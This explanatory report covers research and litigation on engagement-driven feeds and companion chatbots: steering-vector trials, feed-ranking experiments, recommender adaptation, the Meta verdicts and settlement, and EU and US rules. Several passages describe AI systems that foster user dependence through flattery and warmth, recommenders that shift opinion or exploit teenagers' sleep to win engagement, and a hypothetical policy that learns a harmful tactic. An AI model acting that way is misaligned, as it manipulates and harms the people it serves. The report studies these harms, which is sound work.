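The clearest way to separate the effects of a model's behaviour from those of heavy use is to vary the behaviour and keep the amount of use about the same. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

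The researchers used a *steering vector*, a pattern added to or subtracted from the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model. Adding it made the model joke, express emotions, claim to have experiences of its own and show interest in a friendship. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. A multiplier λ, from −1 to +1, set the strength. Participants didn't know the value of λ and couldn't easily override it with their own instructions. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics.

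In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people's sadness at the end of conversations increased, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also raised people's stated interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which researchers also see in addiction.

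Attachment and engagement peaked at about λ = 0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. Among 100 commercial and open models rated for relationship-seeking on the same scale, the typical 2025 release scored about 0.28, and newer models scored higher than older ones.

Using the relationship-seeking versions for a month had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05, which rules out all but very small average effects. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Giving the model a memory of past conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

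Kirk and colleagues also looked for a vulnerable minority. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence, based on survey answers rather than diagnoses, because these participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because the classification sorts people into four groups by whether each measure rose or fell, and random variation alone would put roughly a quarter of people in each group. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also personal instead of political, there was about one more for every 11 people.

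The trial could not show compulsive use because the schedule fixed when people talked to the chatbot. In one behavioural test, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to it at the end, and 44% did. People who had talked to the chatbot for a month were about twice as likely to do so as those in a separate study who had talked to it once.

The researchers made these models friendlier without using reinforcement learning. The trial is still relevant to how companies train assistants, because they usually collect ratings of single conversations, where a relationship-seeking model has its greatest advantage. Ratings collected after a month would favour it less. Rewarding return visits might not reduce that advantage, because people came to want more AI companionship even as they enjoyed the conversations less.

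## Effects on public opinion and on whole platforms

A harm is *societal* when it falls on people jointly, for instance through an election result or the quality of the news. It can reach people who never open the app, whereas the harm from scrolling until three in the morning falls mostly on the person scrolling. Feeds could cause societal harm even if each user changes too little to notice.

### How small changes add up

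Suppose 100 million people plan to vote, and one candidate leads by 50.4 million to 49.6 million. A feed reaches 30 million of these voters and causes a net 2% of them to switch from the leader to the rival. That shifts 600,000 votes, and the rival wins by 50.2 million to 49.8 million. An experiment with a few hundred users would probably be too small to detect a 2% shift.

A single ranking rule can push millions of voters the same way at once, whereas the influences of friends, newspapers and colleagues push in many directions and partly cancel out. The resulting swing is not necessarily harmful, since the feed may have shown voters something true and important. But the outcome then depends on a rule that voters didn't choose and mostly can't see.

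Feeds also influence the people who write posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment". The ranking rewards some messages, posters learn which ones spread, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. This can happen even if the feed never changes any reader's opinion. For example, a local newspaper might find that its angriest headlines reach ten times as many people as the others. If it then writes more of them, people without an account will also read them in the printed edition.

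### Opinion, hostility and exposure

In public debate, "polarisation" often refers to three different things. *Opinion polarisation* is a growing distance between groups' views. If Democrats average 4 and Republicans 6 on a ten-point scale about immigration, a move to 3 and 7 is opinion polarisation, but a move to 5 and 7 shifts public opinion as a whole by one point without widening the gap.

*Affective polarisation* is growing hostility towards the other side. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Two groups can come to dislike each other more without disagreeing more.

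*Exposure to one-sided content*, often called a filter bubble, refers to what the feed shows, not what the user thinks. More balanced exposure doesn't necessarily make users more moderate. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated feed, posts from the opposing side strengthened users' existing loyalties.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Around the 2020 US election, academics ran several experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) describes one in which, for three months, some consenting users kept their usual ranked feed and others got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first.

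The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. Users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The researchers detected no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Another experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). This reduced the political news they saw but had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions. A third experiment reduced what people saw from sources that shared their politics, which didn't change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

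In a related study, Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues examined only exposure. They found that liberal and conservative Facebook users saw largely separate sets of news links, and concluded that the ranking algorithm increased the separation. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, a 2023 letter in *Science*, argues that ranking did not increase partisan separation overall in that sample and period. Even if it did, the experiment on like-minded sources suggests that greater separation need not change what people believe.

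A later and more serious criticism of the chronological-feed experiment is that, for part of the study, it compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual. After the election, Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) shows that these emergency measures reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, Courthouse News reports.

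The criticism weakens any claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was about 41% smaller in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and the emergency measures may explain some of that gap. The criticism weakens the result on attitudes less, because the measures, if anything, widened the difference in misinformation between the two groups, and their attitudes still didn't measurably diverge. But the experiment can't show how the usual algorithm would have affected people in those weeks.

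Research on false beliefs fits this picture of limited effects. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) followed two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic, and tracked their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram did not predict a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study measured overall use, so it could have missed harm from a particular way of ranking content.

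### Ranking by what people say they want

Engagement ranking treats a click or reply as a sign that someone wants more of the same. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Each user then rated their own set of about twenty tweets in random order.

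The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). People also felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (by 0.17). They liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall (by 0.06), but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's A/B tests had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer.

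Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten highest-scoring of the same tweets. Each person had said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it, and the researchers scored yes as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's.

But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's feelings towards the two sides also didn't differ significantly from their feelings under the engagement feed. A feed can therefore match what each user wants more closely while making political debate more one-sided.

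The researchers changed the rule slightly so that when two tweets had the same score, it chose the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. These feeds were exploratory and used only twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A platform could choose from a much larger supply, perhaps including civil posts from opponents that people would be glad to see.

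More recent research suggests why engagement might differ from people's stated wishes. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues compared the posts that X promoted to 715 American users with posts from the accounts those users followed. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that the followed accounts tended to match users' stated values, while the algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with them. Likes and reposts matched users' values better than replies did, since people often reply in order to argue. X weights replies heavily, so arguing with a post may bring more posts like it. The researchers propose this loop as an explanation but did not test it experimentally.

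People also disagree about whether they want algorithmic ranking. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a September 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. These users may scroll more because they like the algorithm, or they may have come to like it through use.

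### Moving hostile posts up and down

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead changed only the position of hostile political posts. *Science* published the experiment in November 2025.

The researchers recruited American X users in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 completed the ten-day study. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight, and such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

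After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts chosen to match the person's politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feed ranking stayed the same. The extension didn't delete anything, and about three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees cooler (0.2 to 4.8). While using the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness if they saw fewer hostile posts and more if they saw more, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but this difference had gone by the final survey.

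Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison makes the effect sound more lasting than the evidence shows, because they measured it the day after the experiment ended. The intervals are also wide, so the effect could have been very small. Still, this is good evidence that the choice of posts can raise or lower hostility. The experiment does not measure how much X's own algorithm contributes to hostility.

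### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people. Before the study, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on separately from the effects of turning it off.

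Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, about 25% of people who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on these views. Turning it on or off did not significantly change party loyalty or hostility towards the other party. The algorithm may still have widened the gap between the parties' views, because the shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The sample was too small to test that difference reliably.

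The researchers found that conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, and posts from news organisations 58% less common. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, at the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

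This helps to explain why turning the algorithm off had so little effect. People keep following the accounts they found through it, and posts from those accounts still fill the chronological feed. Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were different to begin with. The result held after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits they couldn't observe, such as a desire for control.

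The political tilt seems to have continued. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) finds that X's algorithm increased exposure to right-leaning content by 22% for left-leaning users and 25% for right-leaning users. It reduced exposure to left-leaning content by 17% for right-leaning users but did not significantly change it for left-leaning users. Exposure to toxic content rose by 80% for left-leaning users, with no significant change for the others.

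The concern is that a company's ranking rule can move opinion in either direction without users knowing. A conservative shift is no more harmful in itself than a liberal one. The direction of the shift need not reflect the owner's politics, since earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

### Why the experiments disagree

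The experiments differ in what they changed, for how long and what they measured:

| Experiment | Comparison | Length | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed replaced with newest first, on Facebook and Instagram | Three months | No detectable effect on polarisation or other key attitudes |
| Milli and colleagues | Ten ranked tweets against the ten newest | One survey | Worse feelings about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations |
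| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down, or more of them inserted | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer, or 2.5 cooler |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | Newest first replaced with X's ranked feed | Seven weeks | Views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, hostility unchanged |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | X's ranked feed replaced with newest first | Seven weeks | No significant effect |

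Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after each tweet, and such reactions may fade within hours. The Meta experiments measured attitudes over months, but many participants had already used ranked feeds for years, and a few months without ranking may not undo the effects of that use.

The choice of which outcome to measure matters as much. Party loyalty is hard to change, but views on a current investigation or a foreign leader change more easily. If Gauthier and colleagues had measured only loyalty and hostility, they would have reported no political effect either.

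A chronological feed is also not a neutral baseline. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have opposite effects on attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by moving only hostile posts. The platforms also differ, and Facebook in 2020 may not have had the political tilt of X in 2023.

None of these experiments measures the effect on people who write posts. Suppose ranking gives a page 100,000 extra views for every angry post, and an experiment moves 1% of users to a chronological feed. The page loses about 1,000 of those views, so its writers have no reason to change their posts. People in the experiment therefore read posts written for the ranked feed, whichever feed they use. If the whole platform changed, writers might adapt, and the effect could be much larger, or smaller if they found new ways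 to attract attention. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their study misses this response, and Clementson argues that it explains how weak effects on individual beliefs can coexist with serious risks to the information supply. That is possible, but finding no effect on beliefs isn't evidence that the supply has deteriorated.

### How a campaign changed the recommender

Luo and colleagues' study of the sleep-reminder campaign shows that a recommender can also adapt to an experiment. The platform ran the campaign for about a week in spring 2022, with a tenth of its registered users in the treatment group. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others and published their analysis in June 2026.

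The intervention changed at most one recommendation per person, because the ranking boost for reminder videos stopped as soon as a user had received one. The average user of the platform gets about 400 recommendations a day. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Yet the treatment group's total use was 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and its late-night use was 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

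The campaign also changed the mix of videos, although this had nothing to do with its purpose. Over those eight weeks, the share of recommendations about games rose by 3.9% relative to the control group, while the share about books fell by 2.4%, current affairs by 1.3% and civic news by 0.9%. People in the treatment group still received slightly more civic news in total, because they used the app more.

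To check whether the recommender had learned from the campaign, Luo and colleagues analysed its recommendations separately from what people chose to watch. Recommendations tended to increase most for topics that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. The proportion of recommended videos that people watched rose across almost all topics, regardless of how often they had appeared alongside celebrity videos. These results are more consistent with the system having updated its estimates of users' interests than with a simple advertising effect, in which the celebrities made people keener on related videos. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

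Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The researchers expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The results also imply that late-night use rose by 93% during the campaign among people who saw a reminder only because of the boost. That is a surprisingly large effect for one video of under thirty seconds, and repeating the experiment would help establish whether it is real.

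The same learning complicates other experiments on feeds. A recommender trains partly on data from both groups, so what it learns from the treatment group can change the control group's feeds and make the measured effect too small. An intervention's effect may also grow, fade or reverse after the first week, once the system has learned from people's responses. For example, if X permanently moved hostile posts down, its algorithm would train on behaviour in a calmer feed, and a one-week trial can't show what it would then promote.

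### Ranking without planning ahead

None of these experiments compares a reinforcement-learning policy with another kind of ranking. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet in any of ten ways, such as reposting it, replying to it or staying on it for two minutes. The short-video platform combined predictions of viewing time, likes and shares into a weighted score. As described, both systems are closer to supervised ranking than to one that plans ahead. Feeds can therefore shift opinions, and adapt to the behaviour they cause, without long-horizon training.

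Such training could add an incentive to recommend accounts that people will follow and return for, since each new account they follow changes their later feeds. Any effect on politics would depend on which accounts bring people back. X's algorithm increased the share of posts from entertainment accounts by 9 percentage points and the share of conservative posts by 3 points, so a system that maximised engagement might mostly lead people to entertainment accounts.

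In the reranking experiment, showing users more or fewer hostile posts for a week had no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Russell's argument requires that changing users raises later reward, and these results count against a large reward for making people hostile, at least within a week. Piccardi and colleagues had only 1,256 participants, too few to rule out a small one.

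The comparison suggested for studying compulsive use, between long-horizon and myopic feeds, could also cover politics if it assigned whole communities to one feed or the other and tracked people's opinions and what they write for months. Assigning communities would capture some of the effects on writers that assigning individuals misses. Outside researchers could hardly run such a test without access to the platform's systems.

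## How courts and regulators treat engagement-driven design

Courts can make a company hand over internal research that outside scientists rarely see, but they use it to answer narrower questions than scientists ask. No law discussed here forbids an influence incentive as such. A plaintiff or regulator has to prove the elements that a particular law sets out, which usually include a duty, a breach of it, a harm and a causal link. The main legal routes differ in what they require:

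| Legal route | What the company did wrong | Link to harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence (Los Angeles) | Took too little care in design, or failed to warn | The conduct was a substantial factor in one person's injury | Injury to that person |
| Consumer protection (New Mexico jury) | Misled people about the product's risks | Young people used it because they weren't properly informed | Number of users misled |
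| Public nuisance (New Mexico judge) | Unreasonably interfered with a public right | The conduct contributed significantly | Harm to the community |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Used a manipulative technique or exploited a vulnerability | The system distorted people's behaviour | Significant, and at least reasonably likely |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk | No individual case needed | A risk is enough |

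### The Los Angeles verdict

A young woman known in court as KGM, or Kaley, brought the first of these claims to produce a verdict against a feed's design over one person's injury. She said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. Her lawyers argued that the companies had been negligent and blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable (Common Dreams, *Earthquake for Big Tech*, 2026). The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

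The defence disputed both the addiction and its cause. Fortune's *Google lawyer on YouTube* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyer pointed to KGM's troubled home life and said that three of her therapists, all of whom believe social media addiction exists, had never diagnosed her with it. The Daily Journal's *Google tells jurors plaintiff not addicted to YouTube in bellwether trial* reports that YouTube's lawyer told jurors "infinite scroll is not infinite" and cited KGM's average watch time. KGM could win even if jurors partly accepted these arguments, because under California law a company's conduct can be a substantial factor in an injury that also has other causes.

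On 9 June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). A month later, the Associated Press reported that Meta had appealed (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The case was the first of at least nine trials planned from thousands of similar claims before the same judge (ABA Journal, *YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily*). Its result doesn't bind later juries, but it gives both sides an idea of what a claim might be worth.

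### New Mexico's verdict and the order that followed

New Mexico sued Meta on behalf of the whole state, so it did not have to prove what had happened to any one child. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes both stages of the case. In March, a jury decided that Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations, based on the number of under-18s who used a platform because they weren't properly informed or who would have stayed away if they had been. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, the total was $375 million.

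Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury, and on 6 August ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance. Traditional examples of public nuisances include a foul-smelling horse corral and a sewage plant that contaminates groundwater. Meta had compared its platforms to a factory, arguing that a court may stop a factory's pollution but not shut the factory down. The judge accepted the comparison and treated the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. In *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, Lubin (2026), who testified in the case as an expert witness, calls this the first finding that a social media platform caused a public nuisance.

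Scientifically, causation was the weakest part of the state's case. One of its experts estimated that 21% of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He based this on published studies and on data from a 2023 survey, which he adjusted for the other influences the survey covered. This adjustment can't rule out that unhappy teenagers use social media more for reasons the survey didn't cover. The estimate also applies to social media in general, while the deactivation experiments described earlier tested Facebook and Instagram and found only small average effects on adults. Meta's experts said research had not definitively established causation.

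The judge found their approach too restrictive and instead weighed all the evidence together, including testimony from a psychiatrist and school staff. In law, a cause need not be the only one, and he held that other companies' contributions did not excuse Meta's. Even without the percentages, he thought it highly probable that displaying popularity and encouraging use at all hours would make teenagers more anxious and lead them to lose sleep. That is a reasonable basis for a civil judgment, but it doesn't measure how much harm the recommender caused.

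A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), he also ordered warnings, hidden like counts, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. In Meta's data, the 1% of New Mexico teenagers who spent the most time on Facebook were there for nearly five hours a day, so the limit would affect them but few others.

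The order does not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations. ABC News reports that the judge reasoned that restricting only Meta's features would harm it competitively, because rivals use the same ones. KANW (2026) reports that he also repeatedly cited free-speech law and the federal protection for websites that carry other people's posts. Meta said it would appeal. In October it also lost a separate New Mexico case, which was not about engagement-driven design. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that a judge in that case ordered Meta to pay a larger sum, $25 billion, for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech.

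### The states' trial and settlement

The largest case went to trial in federal court in California on 18 August 2026 and settled eight days later. State attorneys general had accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data on children under 13. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, at up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

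The judge signed the agreement the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta has six months to make the product changes, which puts the deadline in late February 2027, and ten years to pay. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

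- A default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift.
- A default block on use from midnight to 6 a.m., again with a parental override.
- No notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours.
- No display of like counts.
- The option of a feed that isn't personalised.

If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block gets longer. This partly solves the competitive problem that troubled the New Mexico judge. An independent auditor will report on whether Meta complies.

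These terms regulate when and how long teenagers use the apps, and mostly leave the recommender's reward unchanged. A daily limit weakens one incentive to influence users, since making a teenager want a third hour adds no reward that day. But the recommender can still increase its reward by turning a half-hour user into a two-hour one. Because of the settlement, the federal court never decided whether the states' claims were true.

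### The training objective as evidence

Both trials included evidence about what the recommenders optimise. In Los Angeles, KGM's lawyer questioned Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, about an old company goal of reaching a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. According to Dawn, Goodrow replied that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time". He also told jurors that the recommendation algorithm doesn't encourage endless scrolling (Dinzeo, 2026, *YouTube VP defends design at Calif. addiction trial; youth ad-revenue study probed*). A company-wide goal isn't necessarily the reward used to train its recommender, although YouTube's published tests of reinforcement learning did measure viewing time and engagement.

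In the New Mexico case, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified as an expert on social media algorithms, said that Meta uses engagement-maximising recommenders for all users, including teenagers. An internal Meta presentation from June 2023 described teen ranking as "especially driven by engagement terms". The New Mexico First Judicial District Court accepted this evidence and found that Meta had designed features to optimise engagement and that these features harmed teenagers.

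Another document, a graphic from 2020, linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. A 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app so late at night that it would cut into most people's sleep.

Narayanan also suggested alternatives, such as asking users more often what they value and measuring value "over the long run". He said that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments. A longer horizon might discourage clickbait, but measuring return visits over a year instead of clicks over a week would give Meta's systems a greater reward for making users form habits.

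The court based its judgment on Meta's engagement objective, the features that served it and the resulting harm. It did not need to find that the recommender had learned to change what teenagers want, and it made no such finding. The judgment therefore provides little evidence about whether long-horizon reinforcement learning is more dangerous than the supervised ranking the court found harmful.

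### Is ranking speech or product design?

The companies' main legal objection is that choosing which posts to show is an editorial decision about other people's speech, and that they should no more be liable for an absorbing feed than a newspaper is for an absorbing front page. In the United States, they rely on the First Amendment, which limits government control of speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post.

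The plaintiffs answer that they are suing over the product. The New Mexico Department of Justice says its case is about addictive, engagement-optimised design and weak age checks. Judge Biedscheid agreed that Section 230 did not apply, because the state wanted to hold Meta responsible for its own features, not for users' posts. He relied partly on a Nevada ruling that let a claim against TikTok proceed based on a duty to provide a reasonably safe app.

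One test of this answer is whether the harm would remain if every post were harmless. A notification at 2 a.m. wakes a child and infinite scroll removes a stopping point, whatever the posts contain. Ranking is harder to separate from content. A system that keeps choosing posts about extreme dieting harms someone largely because of what those posts contain, and an order to rank them lower looks much more like control of speech. The New Mexico judge's reluctance to interfere with the algorithm fits this distinction, even though he had rejected Section 230 as a defence to liability.

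Section 230 shields platforms from liability only for other people's content. In 2024, a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that recommending a video was TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not protect it. But if ranking is the company's own expression, the First Amendment may protect it instead.

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, also from 2024, the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, but it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. A policy trained purely on clicks could belong to this undecided category, since nobody at the company has expressed a view about any of the posts. Most real feeds combine learned predictions with rules against some kinds of content, so they will rarely fit clearly into either category. In 2025, another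 federal appeals court let most of a California law on "addictive feeds" for minors stand for the time being, partly because whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on the facts of that feed.

### The European rules

European law relies less on individual lawsuits and addresses manipulation directly. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

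A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it has the same threshold of significant harm. Under the act's recitals, which explain how to read it, harm can accumulate over time. This matters for feeds, since one evening of scrolling would rarely meet that threshold. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

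These bans leave out many cases. The autoplay countdown from the earlier hard cases is visible, so it may not impair a user's ability to make an informed decision. Lonely or sad adults don't clearly have one of the listed vulnerabilities, although they may be the easiest for a chatbot to influence. A feed that slightly worsens millions of people's moods might not significantly harm any one of them.

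The Digital Services Act is better suited to small effects spread over many people. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks from the design of their recommender systems. These risks include serious effects on physical and mental well-being, on minors and on elections. The companies must take reasonable measures to reduce them, such as changing the recommender. They must also explain the recommender's main parameters and offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling the user.

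Letting users choose a feed without profiling is a weak remedy if the app keeps reversing their choice. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened Facebook or Instagram. Even a lasting choice would not undo earlier influence, since people who leave X's algorithmic feed keep following the accounts it led them to follow.

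The European Commission's first completed case on addictive design concerned TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU in 2024 and made a binding promise not to bring it back. That year the Commission also opened an investigation into whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children.

In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's ordinary design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. It said that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and had overlooked signs of compulsive use such as time spent in the app at night. It suggested changes including effective screen-time breaks and a different recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. A company can reply to a preliminary finding before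 the Commission makes a final decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors come closest to regulating the reward itself. The guidelines, which were published in 2025 and are not binding in themselves, advise platforms to give more weight to what children say they want to see and less to their behaviour. Milli and colleagues tested a similar stated-preference ranking on Twitter, and both approaches may have the drawback that people ask for one-sided content.

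The planned Digital Fairness Act would extend consumer law to addictive design, including on services too small to fall under the systemic-risk rules. The Commission consulted on it in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so it creates no duties yet.

### Companion chatbots

The first American laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with disclosure and crisis response. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires a companion service to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide, requires break reminders for known minors and lets injured users sue.

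An early version of the California bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that clause, so a company can follow the final law and still train its chatbot to bring people back. HB 2225, a 2026 bill in Washington State, is closer to the early version because it names techniques such as excessive praise intended to prolong a minor's use.

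Lawsuits have concentrated on deaths, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a Florida mother blamed Character.AI for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the mother's claims proceed. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech, and accepted that the app could count as a product where the claims concerned its design. The company and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design caused the death.

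*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, is closer to the problem of feedback gaming. The parents allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster dependence through memory, human-like warmth and constant agreement. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that their son broke its rules and got around its safeguards. To show that training on users' approval contributed, the parents would need evidence about the rewards and how they changed the model's replies. OpenAI's public account of its April 2025 update shows that such records can exist, but OpenAI released that update after he died, so it did not affect his conversations.

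Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity than social networks do, because their own systems write the replies. But it may be no easier to prove that chatbots cause harm, since people already in distress may use them more.

### A harmful tactic that nobody chose

Suppose a social network rewards its notification policy for every message that users open. The policy learns that some 15-year-olds who sleep badly will open messages at one in the morning, and it starts sending them messages at that hour. The messages are all true, no engineer chose the tactic, and A/B tests show only a small rise in average use.

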